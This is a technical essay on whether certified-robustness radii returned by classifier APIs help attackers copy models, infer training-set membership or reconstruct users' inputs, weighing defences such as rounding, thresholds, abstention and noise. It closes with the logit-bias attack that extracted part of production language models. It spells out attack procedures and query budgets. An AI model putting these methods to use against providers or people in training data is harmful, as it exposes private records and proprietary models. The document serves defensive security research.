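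Shafran and colleagues estimate that a company could pay people about $2,000 to $2,400 to label all of CIFAR-10, so an attack with 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than about $0.00012. Certifying all of those queries would take 2 trillion forward passes, or about 70 years on one graphics card at Cohen and colleagues' speed for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are smaller and take less time, but an attack on this scale is still unrealistic unless the provider uses a fast predictor. An attack with 3,000 well-chosen images is more plausible, and it would be cheaper than human labelling at any price up to $0.80 per answer.

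### Training a copy on radii

An attacker could use a radius in two ways while training a copy, and neither seems difficult to implement. The first is to treat the radius as a training target. For the cat photograph, a radius of 0.63 at σ = 0.5 corresponds to a vote share of about 0.9. The attacker adds noise to the photograph many times, runs the copy on the noisy versions, and adjusts it until about 90% of its labels are "cat". For a model with a Lipschitz certificate, the target would be the gap between the top two scores, R × L.

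Matching the vote share is safer than placing the copy's boundary exactly 0.63 from the photograph, because the original's boundary may be much further away.

The other way is to use the radius as a constraint. Every image within 0.63 of the photograph is also labelled "cat", so one certified response provides an unlimited number of correctly labelled images. Training on most of them would improve the copy very little. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28, so an attacker who trains on noisy copies is already using images far outside that radius in random directions. To benefit from the guarantee, the attacker would have to search within the radius for the image that the copy is most likely to get wrong and train on it, which is adversarial training with a different limit for each image.

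Several things would restrict the gain from either method:

- A radius is one number. On CIFAR-10, a full set of class frequencies has nine independent numbers, and it shows which wrong classes the model finds plausible.
- Many images get the maximum radius, from which the copy learns only that the vote share is very high.
- The system abstains on inputs close to a boundary, which are the ones a copy most needs to learn about.
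- The copy has to label many noisy versions of every image during training, which makes each training step more expensive.

An attacker who only wants the labels can also train an ordinary network, without noise, to imitate the smoothed classifier. The copy would not produce certificates, but it would need only one forward pass per input, compared with at least 100 for the original.

### Robust models may be easier to copy anyway

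A provider that starts offering certificates usually also trains the model differently, using noisy images or adversarial examples. This training could make the model easier to copy even if customers never see a radius. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested this with image classifiers in *Careful What You Wish For*. They trained some models normally and others on adversarial examples, used each model's class probabilities to label a public dataset, and trained copies on the labelled data.

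In the best cases, copies of the adversarially trained models reached 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of the other models, with less than three quarters of the queries. They also inherited some of the originals' resistance to adversarial examples. The attackers saw probabilities, so the effect might be smaller for an API that returns labels instead.

Khaled and colleagues did not test smoothed or certified models, but their finding is still relevant because Salman and colleagues use adversarial examples to train base classifiers for smoothing. There is a theoretical reason to expect something similar for Lipschitz models. Khouna and colleagues describe an attack by Dissanayake and Dutta whose guarantee on the copy's fidelity depends on the Lipschitz constants of the original and the copy. Providers who want useful Lipschitz certificates have to keep the original's constant small,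 which limits how sharply its scores can vary between the points an attacker has queried.

The certified model's smoothness complicates any comparison between an ordinary API and a certified one. If copies of the certified model turned out better, the cause could be the returned radii, the smoother model or both. Withholding the radii would help only to the extent that the radii were the cause.

### An experiment that would settle it

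Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right baseline for any explanation is the same attacker without it. For radii, this gives

gain = fidelity with labels and radii − fidelity with labels alone,

where the original model, the query images, the number of queries and the copy's architecture are the same in both cases. A smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier would be a sensible original, because researchers have published both certificates and copying attacks for that dataset. Four groups of copies would be enough:

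| What the copy learns from | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Labels | The baseline |
| Labels and shuffled radii | Measures the effect of training for robustness without real information |
| Labels and true radii | Measures the effect of the returned radius |
| Class frequencies | Shows how much the radius leaves out |

The experimenter would create the shuffled group by swapping radii among images of the same class. Any training method that uses a radius also makes the copy smoother, and the smoothing alone might bring it closer to a smooth original. If the true radii did no better than the shuffled ones, an attacker could get the same benefit by guessing radii, and the API would have leaked nothing useful for copying.

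The experimenter should run all four comparisons both with images from the original model's distribution and with unrelated images, because the choice of images greatly affected how useful probabilities were in the tests by Shafran and colleagues. A separate comparison between label-only copies of a normally trained model and a model trained on noise would measure the effect that Khaled and colleagues found.

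Measuring fidelity only on ordinary test images could miss most of the difference between the two copies, because both would probably get the easy images right. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fidelity as agreement even on adversarial inputs, so the test should include images close to the original's boundary. The results should also show fidelity at several query budgets, from perhaps 500 to 50,000, because raising final fidelity by one point may matter less than reaching the same fidelity with half the queries.

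The experiment is practical because the experimenter can compute the radii once and reuse them for every copy of the model. Certifying 10,000 images with 10,000 noisy versions of each requires 100 million forward passes. At the ImageNet speed, that would take about 30 hours on one graphics card, and CIFAR-10 images would take less time.

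## Does a returned radius expose training data or the user's input?

A returned radius could expose two kinds of personal data. A caller who has someone's record can submit it and use the radius as a clue to whether the record was in the training data. Someone who sees another customer's answer, on a shared screen or in a log, can use the radius to work out what that customer submitted.

### Why training records lie further from the boundary

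Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but that can be enough to do harm. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients to predict their reaction to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person had cancer.

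These attacks exploit overfitting, where a model fits its training records better than new ones. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) explains that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. Records not used in training therefore tend to be closer to the boundary.

For logistic regression with two classes, the distance to the boundary gives an attacker the same information as the confidence score, because both depend on w·x + b. Choquette-Choo and colleagues hypothesized that a similar relationship holds for neural networks. Their attack estimates a record's distance to the boundary and predicts that the record was in the training data if the distance exceeds a threshold. It assigns misclassified records a distance of zero.

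A distance helps an attacker only if it gives higher accuracy than a much simpler attack, which predicts "member" for every record that the model classifies correctly. On an even mix of members and non-members, the simple attack's accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the model's training and test accuracy. If the model is right on 100% of training records and 80% of new ones, the simple attack is right 60% of the time.

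### Certified radii of members and non-members

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured both certified radii and the distances an attacker finds by searching for the boundary. They trained six networks on each of four image datasets, using fewer training images each time to increase overfitting.

Their search used HopSkipJump. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on 100 images, it had to move members an average distance of 1.08 to change their labels, compared with 0.11 for non-members. They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The search reached an AUC of about 0.90 against a network trained on 2,000 images.

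They then estimated certified radii by randomized smoothing. These are the averages for CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.139 | 0.120 |
| 2,000 | 0.187 | 0.145 |
| 1,500 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0.119 |
| 500 | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.181 | 0.091 |

Members had the larger average radius in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the four datasets. The exception was the face network with the most training images (0.057 for members and 0.061 for non-members). Li and Zhang see a general trend towards larger gaps with more overfitting, although the network trained on 500 images hardly shows one.

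This is the most direct evidence that certified radii carry a membership signal, but it consists of averages. Li and Zhang did not report an attack that used the radii, and two groups with different averages can still overlap heavily. They also define the radius relative to the true class, so misclassified images presumably count as zero. Part of the gap between the averages would then come from misclassifications, which the simple attack already exploits. On the 100-image network, that attack had an AUC of 0.815, which implies accuracy was 63 points lower on new images than on training images.

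The certified radius also looks like a weaker signal of membership than the search distance. On that network, the average search distance was almost ten times as large for members as for non-members, while the average certified radius was only twice as large. The comparison is rough because the search distances are for the original network and the radii are for its smoothed version.

A smoothing radius probably makes training records harder to distinguish from other records. Training records are the most likely to reach the cap, and all records at the cap get the same radius. The noisy copies also lie far from the original record, so if the network has memorized only a small region around a training image, most of the copies will fall outside it.

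### What a returned radius would save the attacker

Li and Zhang capped their search at 15,000 queries per image. The results for the most overfitted networks levelled off after about 2,500, and even 131 queries gave an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried counting correct labels on noisy copies of the record, much as a caller would to recover a withheld radius. On data other than images, this attack used 10,000 queries per record and came within 4 percentage points of attacks that used confidence scores. A single certified response would replace those queries and give a more precise estimate, because the provider uses 100,000 copies. However, the attacker would have to accept the provider's noise level, whereas Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned theirs to improve the attack.

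A certified radius would also be more consistent than a distance found by search. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), the usual HopSkipJump search misses the nearest boundary for more than half of images, and its result depends heavily on the random starting image. Certified radii returned for the same image differ only by sampling error. The paper's attack also compares a record's distance with those of neighbouring points, which a caller could do with one query per point if the API returned radii.

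The saving is smaller compared with newer attacks. *OSLO* (2024) criticizes earlier label-only attacks for needing many queries and proposes a one-shot alternative. Oksuz and colleagues describe another label-only attack, by Ma and colleagues, that is limited to 500 queries.

Returning a radius could undo a provider's existing defence against membership inference. MemGuard adds carefully chosen noise to a model's confidence scores without changing the predicted label. In Li and Zhang's tests on a CIFAR-10 network, MemGuard cut the AUC of a score-based attack from 0.87 to 0.52, but their boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels, stayed at 0.87. Randomized smoothing calculates the radius from counts of predicted labels, so MemGuard would not change the radius either.

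### When training for certificates increases the leak

Li and Zhang smoothed ordinary networks. A provider who wants useful certificates would normally train the network for them, and that training can itself make members of the training set easier to identify.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested three training methods that use verification. Each method minimizes a proven upper bound on the loss when every pixel may change by up to a set amount. For Yale Face, a set of photographs of 38 people, that amount was 8 brightness steps.

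Song and colleagues ran three attacks. One used the model's confidence in the true class on the original image, and another used its confidence on an adversarial example. The third used the verified confidence, which is the lowest confidence in the true class that the verifier cannot rule out within the limit. Each attack predicted "member" when the confidence was above a threshold. They picked the threshold that worked best, so the results are close to the worst case. Guessing would score 50%.

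| Training on Yale Face | Original image | Adversarial example | Verified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85% | 54.27% | n/a |
| Duality-based | 55.90% | 60.40% | 64.48% |
| Abstract interpretation | 65.11% | 65.64% | 67.05% |
| Interval bound propagation | 60.45% | 66.28% | 76.05% |

Verified confidence gave the most accurate attack on all three certified models. It comes from the same kind of calculation as a radius, but it measures how well the prediction holds up at a fixed distance rather than how far the prediction holds.

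A yes-or-no certificate would have leaked about as much as the radius in the worst case. The network trained with interval bound propagation was verifiably right on 89.58% of training images and 36.77% of test images. An attacker who knows the true classes and predicts "member" for every image with a correct, certified label would be right about 76.4% of the time. This figure is calculated from the reported accuracies; the paper does not test the attack.

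Song and colleagues attribute the leak to robust training, which makes predictions stable around the training records, though that stability carries over poorly to new ones. In effect, the training adds virtual points around each real training point, so each record has more influence on the model.

On Fashion-MNIST the leak disappeared. The attacks reached at most 52.67% accuracy on the certified models, against 57.12% on an ordinary one. Song and colleagues attribute this to poor fit, since a model that has not learned its training data well reveals little about it. The certified models classified only 75% to 90% of their own training images correctly. Verification overestimates the worst case, so the virtual points spread beyond the real limit, and these networks were too small to fit them all.

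To check this explanation, they trained small networks on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which was few enough images for them to fit. The best attack on an ordinary network was 71.50% accurate. On the certified networks, attacks using verified confidence were between 72.69% and 78.20% accurate, depending on the limit. As the limit increased, the leak grew at first, then shrank once the networks could no longer fit the data.

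In those CIFAR-10 results, verified confidence beat ordinary confidence on the same certified networks by at most 1.6 percentage points, so withholding the certificate would have made little difference if the API still returned scores. But with interval bound propagation on Yale Face, verified confidence added 15.6 points.

The study covered adversarial training, which Salman and colleagues use for their base classifiers, but not randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a limit of 8 brightness steps raised attack accuracy from 57.43% to 75.67%, and training with smaller limits leaked less.

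### Counterfactual distances and confident guesses

An API that returns counterfactuals already gives the caller a distance, and *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) describes a membership attack that uses this distance and takes one request per record. The simple version applies a threshold to the distance. A stronger version trains similar models on other data to learn which distances are typical of members and non-members.

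Oksuz and colleagues report mixed results for this attack. On HELOC, a set of home-loan applications, one configuration had an AUC of 0.679 and identified 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Several configurations on census and diabetes data performed close to random guessing.

If half of the candidate records are members, 84% of the records flagged at that HELOC setting are members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the figure drops to about 5%. This is why recent work reports how many members an attack finds at a very low rate of false alarms. An attack that identifies 1% of members with near certainty and guesses about everyone else has an average accuracy close to chance, but it still exposes the members it identifies.

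By that standard, robustness can be a strong signal. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack by Liu and colleagues that perturbs parts of an image and tracks how the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It used explanations to choose which parts to perturb, but a version without explanations also did well.

The HELOC figures don't transfer directly to certified radii. A radius might reveal membership more reliably, because it doesn't depend on which counterfactual the provider's algorithm finds, or less reliably, because it is capped. The averages that Li and Zhang report aren't enough to tell which, because they don't show how many members have a larger radius than almost every non-member.

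### What a label reveals about the user's input

A large radius can help protect the data a user submits. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical phone health service that tells a user "insulin recommended". A third party sees the recommendation, knows the user's approximate age and height from a public profile, and tries to infer the user's body mass index. If every input within the certified radius gets the same label, the label cannot help the third party choose between those inputs.

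They prove this with a guessing game:

1. The attacker picks a second input anywhere inside the certified ball around the user's input.
2. A fair coin decides which of the two inputs goes to the classifier, and the attacker sees the resulting label.
3. The attacker guesses which input it was.

The certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the failure probability. When it holds, both inputs get the same label and the attacker is right half the time. When it fails, the proof generously assumes that the attacker is always right. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

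(1 − α) · ½ + α = ½ + α/2.

At α = 0.01, the value they use, that is 50.5%. The proof assumes the smoothed classifier is computed exactly. A real API takes a vote over a finite number of noisy samples, so for an input near the edge of the ball, it could return a different class or abstain.

One test of the idea used medical insurance records and a model that labels people as high or low risk. The attacker knows everything about a person except their age, and sees that the model labeled them "high risk". The attacker submits the same record with different ages to find the youngest age that still gets "high risk", then concludes that the person is between that age and 60, the fixed upper limit of the search.

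Without smoothing, the median interval was 23.50 years. With σ = 1.0 and 5,000 noisy copies, it grew to 29.96 years, while accuracy fell from 100% to 84.21%. At σ = 0.6, the median interval was 27.73 years and accuracy was 92.86%. Jin, Zhang and colleagues point out that stopping at 60 understates the protection.

At σ = 0.1, the median certified radius was 4.97, apparently in years, but the interval was 23.42 years, almost the same as with no smoothing. The certificate guaranteed about five years of uncertainty either way, which the attacker already faced without smoothing. The interval widened only with more noise, which moved the boundary itself.

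### Adding the radius removes the guarantee

The theorem covers answers that contain only the label. Two inputs in the same ball share a label but can have different radii.

Suppose that, with a person's other details fixed, the model labels anyone over 45 "high risk", and the provider smooths over age with σ = 16 years. Ignoring the confidence bound, a 52-year-old gets a radius of 7, and a 56-year-old, who is inside that ball, gets a radius of 11. Both get the same label, but an observer who also sees the radius can tell them apart practically every time, because with 5,000 noisy copies the sampling error of each radius is only about 0.3 years.

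The observer can then work out the age by finding the boundary at 45, which takes about 13 queries, and adding 7 to get 52. If the radius also depends on other details, the observer can submit the known details with each candidate age and look for the matching radius.

This argument is an inference from how the radius works. Jin, Zhang and colleagues consider only attackers who see labels, and treat the radius as the defender's own measure of privacy. Some pairs of inputs would stay indistinguishable, such as two equally far from a flat boundary or two that reach the cap.

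Because of the cap, the noise level that best hid people's ages from an observer of labels, σ = 1.0, is probably the one at which returned radii would reveal the most. At σ = 0.1 in the age test, the median radius appears to have been the maximum possible, because using more copies raised the median by almost exactly as much as it raises the maximum. At least half of the people would then have had the same radius, and an observer would learn little from seeing it. At σ = 1.0, the median was far below the maximum, so the radii would vary much more from person to person.

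The danger is greatest when the observer already knows nearly everything in a record. One radius conveys only about 7 bits, which may be enough to fill in a missing age but is far too few to reconstruct a photograph. Richer outputs can reveal whole records. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Toma and Kikuchi on Shapley values, which explain a prediction with one number for each attribute. For linear regression, the exact values were enough to recover the entire input.

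### Reconstructing faces and copying the model

Jin, Zhang and colleagues also tested model inversion, in which an attacker tries to produce a typical example of a class, such as the face of a person in the training data. They used an attack by Kahla and colleagues that starts from a synthetic face, makes small changes and checks which ones keep the target person's label. It then changes the face in the direction that moves it further inside that person's class. An attempt counts as successful if a separate face classifier recognizes the person.

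The target model identified 1,000 celebrities, and the attack tried to reconstruct 100 of them. The table compares smoothing over 100 noisy copies with two other defences. DP-SGD adds noise during training to limit each record's influence, and randomized response sometimes replaces the label with a random one.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
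| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomized response | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, the attack's success fell to 4%. The comparison with DP-SGD is not much of a test of differential privacy as a guarantee, because Jin, Zhang and colleagues ran DP-SGD with so little noise that, as they acknowledge, its formal guarantee had no practical meaning.

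The protection more likely came from the vote, which smooths out the small label changes that the attack relies on, than from certification. The system returned a label for every query without certifying any of them. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies at σ = 0.1 would certify a radius of only about 0.17, equivalent to changing one pixel value by a sixth of its range.

The attacker could use a returned radius in place of those changes. The attacker needs to know whether a face is moving deeper into the target class, and the radius keeps rising or falling even while every small change returns the same label. This would not require seeing the training data or the scores, but Jin, Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who had radii.

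In their last experiment, Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested model extraction using DisGUIDE, an attack that trains a copy of a model from labels alone. They smoothed a CIFAR-10 classifier at noise levels from 0.01 to 0.10. The copy became less accurate as the noise increased, but so did the original, so at least part of the copy's loss in accuracy came from the damage to the original. They conclude that their guarantee does not extend to model extraction, because it hides small differences around one input, while a copy learns from labels spread across the whole input space.

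## Which changes to the response reduce leakage?

A provider can reveal less by returning something coarser than the full radius. The options range from returning no radius to returning the radius minus some random noise. A useful option gives honest customers the information they need, and any radius it returns is still a valid guarantee. The examples again use the cat photograph, with σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and a certified radius of 0.63. Figures without a named source are calculations.

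### Returning only the label

Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class, without the radius or the class frequencies from which it can be calculated. They expect attacks to take considerably more effort as a result, but they left testing the defence to future work.

If the API returns only the label, without the radius, the customer loses all information about robustness. A hospital that wants a second reader for scans with small radii would have to ask the provider to identify those scans. An attacker can still search for the boundary, copy the model from its labels and attempt some kinds of membership inference.

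Withholding the radius achieves little if callers can learn it another way. If the provider sells the base classifier as a separate product, a caller can recover the radius from about 7,300 of that classifier's labels. Response times could also reveal information about the radius, because some certification methods stop sampling early when the vote is lopsided. At the ImageNet speed that Cohen and colleagues reported, classifying 500 copies takes about half a second and classifying 10,000 takes 11 seconds, so a caller could tell a clear vote from a close one. The provider could prevent this by taking the same time to answer every query.

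### Yes or no at one fixed radius

The provider could return the label and whether the certified radius is at least a fixed value, such as 0.5. That would be enough for the hospital, which only needs to know which scans fall below its limit. Each response would reveal at most one more bit than the label alone.

However, the extra bit gives attackers a second surface to search for. The label changes at the class boundary, while the yes-or-no answer changes wherever the radius crosses 0.5. For a linear classifier, the second surface is parallel to the boundary at a distance of 0.5, so a caller who finds the direction of one also knows the direction of the other.

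The new surface is often easier to work with than the boundary. The cat photograph's radius has to fall by only 0.13 to change "yes" to "no", but it has to fall to zero before the label can change. The yes-or-no answer is based on 100,000 noisy copies, so it is also far more precise than a label based on 100.

An attacker on the surface can estimate a direction by making small random changes to the image. Each answer shows whether a change raised or lowered the radius, but not by how much. On a flat boundary, losing nearly all the digits of the radius only raises the number of changes needed for a CIFAR-10 direction with a cosine of 0.7 from about 1,500 to about 2,400.

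The provider has to choose the threshold, because a caller who can choose it recovers the radius in about eight queries. All customers should also get the same threshold. If one account uses 0.25 and another uses 0.5, an attacker with both accounts can combine the answers.

A fixed threshold also weakens the privacy that Jin, Zhang and colleagues proved for inputs inside the certified radius when the API returns only a label. With a threshold of 0.5, this protection extends only 0.13 from the cat photograph instead of 0.63. The certified radii of two inputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs, so every input within 0.13 of the photograph still gets "cat, yes", but an input further away might get "cat, no".

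### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Alternatively, the API can return a label only when the certificate reaches the fixed radius, and otherwise return no answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds this rule into the network as an extra class that means "no answer".

Their method uses a separate Lipschitz bound, K, for each class's score. For a required radius ε, the score of the "no answer" class is the highest value, over all the rival classes, of

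rival's score + (K for the rival + K for the top class) · ε.

This assumes that the rival class's score rises and the top class's score falls as fast as their bounds allow. Suppose "cat" scores 3.2, "dog" scores 2.0 and both have K = 1. At ε = 0.5, "no answer" scores 2.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.0, so the network returns "cat". At ε = 0.7, "no answer" scores 3.4, so the network abstains. The switch happens at ε = 0.6, the Lipschitz radius.

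Leino and colleagues prove that any two inputs the network labels with different classes are more than 2ε apart. With ε = 0.5, an attacker who starts from a photograph labeled "cat" has to change it by more than 1.0 to get "dog". A certificate of 0.5 on the photograph alone would rule out changes only up to 0.5. The required change is larger because the "dog" image also needs a certificate before the network will label it.

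With this change, the API refuses to answer some queries. At ε = 1.58 on MNIST, the best network gave a correct, certified answer on 63% of test digits, so customers would have received a wrong answer or none on the other 37%. Smaller values of ε lead to fewer refusals.

The refusals also leak information. An attacker who wants a fragile input can look for one where the network abstains, and can trace the edge of the abstaining region the same way as a yes-or-no surface. The network always abstains within ε of the boundary. It may also abstain further away, because the Lipschitz bounds are conservative, so a refusal doesn't prove the boundary is close. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary lies halfway between the abstaining region's two edges.

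Abstaining hides more than returning a label with a yes-or-no answer on whether it is certified, because "cat, no" and "dog, no" both become "no answer". The attacker can still find the edges of the region where the API abstains, but not exactly where the label changes inside it.

A smoothed classifier that abstains on close votes also leaks the vote share through its abstention rate. The provider can avoid this by always returning the most frequent label, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues did in their model inversion and copying tests. They wanted to be sure that an attack failed because of the smoothing and not because the model had abstained. In their age test, which relied on certified radii, they counted abstentions separately because hiding them would have overstated the guarantee.

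### Rounding the radius down

A provider can hide most of a radius's digits by rounding it down before returning it. The guarantee stays valid, because if no input within 0.63 gets a different class, then no input within 0.5 does either. Rounding up to 0.75 would overstate the radius, since the provider has not certified the range between 0.63 and 0.75. Rounding to the nearest value would overstate it about half the time.

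The largest possible radius in this example is about 1.9. If the API rounds each radius down to a multiple of 0.25, it can return only eight values, from 0 to 1.75. Each returned radius then carries at most 3 bits, compared with about 7 useful bits in an unrounded radius.

The rounding step has to be fairly large to reduce leakage much. Rounding down to two decimal places would hide the exact vote count and remove the easiest way to identify sigma from a single radius. But it would still leave about 190 possible values, enough to convey nearly everything useful about the vote share.

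The reported radius is up to 0.25 smaller than the exact one, and about 0.125 smaller on average. This doesn't matter if the reported values include the thresholds customers use to make decisions. A hospital with a limit of 0.5, for example, would send the same scans to its second reader as it would with exact radii.

An attacker can still recover the hidden digits by moving the input. Suppose the API returns 0.5 for the cat photograph, and the attacker moves it in a straight line towards a photograph of a dog. The returned value drops to 0.25 after a distance of 0.26, where the unrounded radius must be 0.5, and to zero after 0.76, where the unrounded radius must be 0.25. Between those two points, the radius fell by 0.25 over a distance of 0.5. If it fell at the same rate over the first 0.26, the photograph's own radius was 0.5 + 0.13 = 0.63.

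The attacker needs about seven queries to find each drop to within 0.01 by bisection, so the attack takes about 14 queries instead of one. The estimate is exact for a flat boundary and approximate for a curved one. Each of the seven edges between the eight possible values is a surface that the attacker can search for, like the one a fixed threshold creates.

Rounding down would work better against an attacker who cannot choose inputs freely. Someone who sees a single rounded radius in another customer's log gets only its 3 bits, unless they can also query the API with guesses about the input.

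Rounding down doesn't solve the floating-point problem either. A radius of 0.5001 becomes 0.5, which leaves almost no margin for a computer's arithmetic errors.

### Subtracting random noise

Noise must only lower the radius if the certificate is to stay valid. Symmetric noise would push about half of the returned radii above what the provider had certified. The provider would have to subtract a random amount, for example between 0 and 0.35. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and lowers the average radius by 0.175, so the customer loses more of the radius than with rounding in steps of 0.25.

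If the API draws new noise for every answer, an attacker can send the same photograph repeatedly and average the answers. After 100 answers, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The attacker then adds back the average reduction of 0.175.

Taking the largest answer is even faster. If the provider stores the vote count and only the subtracted amount changes, the largest of 34 answers will be about 0.01 below the stored radius on average. This largest answer is also a valid certificate, so an honest customer could do the same to recover the radius lost to the noise.

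The provider can stop this by calculating the noise from the photograph and a secret key, so that the same photograph always gets the same answer. But an imperceptibly different copy gets its own noise, so the attacker can still average over 100 such copies, as with single noisy votes.

An attacker can easily average away noise that varies quickly between inputs by querying neighbouring images. A provider could prevent this by making the noise change gradually, so that neighbouring images get almost the same reduction in radius. But an attacker who wants a direction subtracts one nearby radius from another, which would cancel most of the gradual noise.

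### Fixed seeds and fewer samples

A smoothing certificate already contains random error from the noisy copies. The provider can fix the seed, the starting number for the random number generator, so that every input gets the same 100,000 noise patterns. Repeating a query then returns the same radius, so the caller can't average away the sampling error.

Unfortunately, a shared seed makes gradient estimation much easier. In the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation, the sampling error was about as large as the effect of changing one pixel value by 0.2. With shared noise patterns, nearly all the copies vote the same way before and after the change, so their errors cancel. On a flat boundary, about 126 of the 100,000 votes would change, with a random error of about 11 votes, or 0.0003 in the radius. With the same 3,073 queries, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would rise from about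 0.7 to more than 0.99.

A fixed seed also weakens the guarantee. The failure probability of 0.001 applies only to an input chosen without seeing results for the same noise patterns. If the patterns never change, a caller can try many inputs and keep one whose reported radius is too large. That input would get the same invalid certificate every time, whereas new noise would probably correct it on the next query.

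The provider can avoid the shared patterns by deriving a different seed from each input and a secret key. However, the attacker can still average the results for nearly identical images, as they can when the provider fixes the noise for each photograph.

Alternatively, the provider could use fewer noisy copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies are "cat", the certified radius is about 0.56, and a unanimous vote gives the maximum radius, 1.23. The certificate remains valid because the confidence bound becomes more conservative as the sample shrinks. The sampling error rises from 0.003 to 0.027, so an attacker needs 100 times as many queries for the same precision. But each query takes a hundredth of the computation, so the provider does the same total computation to answer the attacker.

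For an API that returns only labels, Jin, Zhang and colleagues found that using fewer copies lowered accuracy and helped the attacker. In their face reconstruction test at σ = 0.08, reducing the number of copies from 100 to 10 lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 78.3% and raised the attack's success rate from 8% to 12%. In the age test at σ = 1.0, reducing the number from 5,000 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 84.21% to 81.95% and narrowed the attacker's median uncertainty about a person's age from 29.96 years to 28.37.

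### Do noisier answers stop copying?

The published tests of this concern labels, but they say a good deal about how attackers cope with noise. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, considered an API that deliberately returns some wrong labels. Suppose an attack needs q queries when every label is correct, and the API now gets each label wrong with probability at most ρ, which is below one half. For two classes, they proved that an attacker can still succeed with

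q · 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ is a small failure probability that the attacker chooses. The attacker simply repeats each query and takes the most common label. If q = 900, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that means repeating every query about 143 times. At ρ = 0.4, it means about 2,300 times.

Better algorithms need far fewer queries. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each, Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered a linear classifier almost exactly from 900 correct labels. When the API got 40% of labels wrong, they used an algorithm designed for noise and needed 36,546 queries, about 41 times as many. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, this raised the cost of copying the model from $0.09 to only $3.65, even though a service with that error rate would be almost worthless to honest customers.

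They also tested a more careful defence, by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, that randomly draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. Labels far from the boundary stay reliable, while those very close to it become nearly random. This defeated the algorithms that query mostly near the boundary, but a much simpler attack still worked. It submits random inputs, multiplies each one by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It needed at most 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1 and around 10 million for an error of 0.001. The defence therefore forces an attacker to make many queries for a precise copy but does little to stop rough copying.

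Noise probably protects a radius even less than it protects a label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that regression, which fits a formula to numerical answers, tolerates noise without repeated queries. An attacker could recover the 784-pixel linear classifier from 785 exact radii. If every radius had a random error of 0.1, about 9,400 queries with random images would still give an estimate of the boundary's direction that has a cosine of 0.995 with the true direction.

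In a more recent test of model copying, Jin, Zhang and colleagues found that using fewer noisy copies of each input tended to lower the accuracy of the attacker's model, but also lowered the original's. Their test did not include radii, so it doesn't establish whether rounding or withholding radii would have protected the model with less harm to customers.

### How language-model APIs restricted log-probabilities

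Language-model companies have already had to decide whether to withdraw a number that customers liked. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. OpenAI's API used to return the logarithms of the five highest probabilities. It also let callers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a "logit bias" to their scores.

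Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined the two features in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a reference token, then subtracted the bias to recover the four tokens' scores. Repeating this gave the scores for the whole vocabulary. The model's last layer computes all those scores from a much shorter list of numbers, which limits how many score lists can be independent of one another. Counting the independent lists reveals the length of the shorter list, known as the model's width, and the lists themselves reveal the last layer up to a linear transformation.

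The attack recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of its babbage model for $12. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated that learning such details about gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $1,000.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to an attack by Carlini and colleagues, who list several defences. Removing logit bias would break legitimate uses, such as forcing the model to answer in a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses and still block the attack. Letting a query use logit bias or return scores, but not both, would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding enough noise to the scores would also prevent the attack but could make the model less useful.

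Withholding the log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker could still adjust the biases until a different token ranked first. This took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed by the best attack with log-probabilities, but it still recovered 18 bits of precision, compared with 23.

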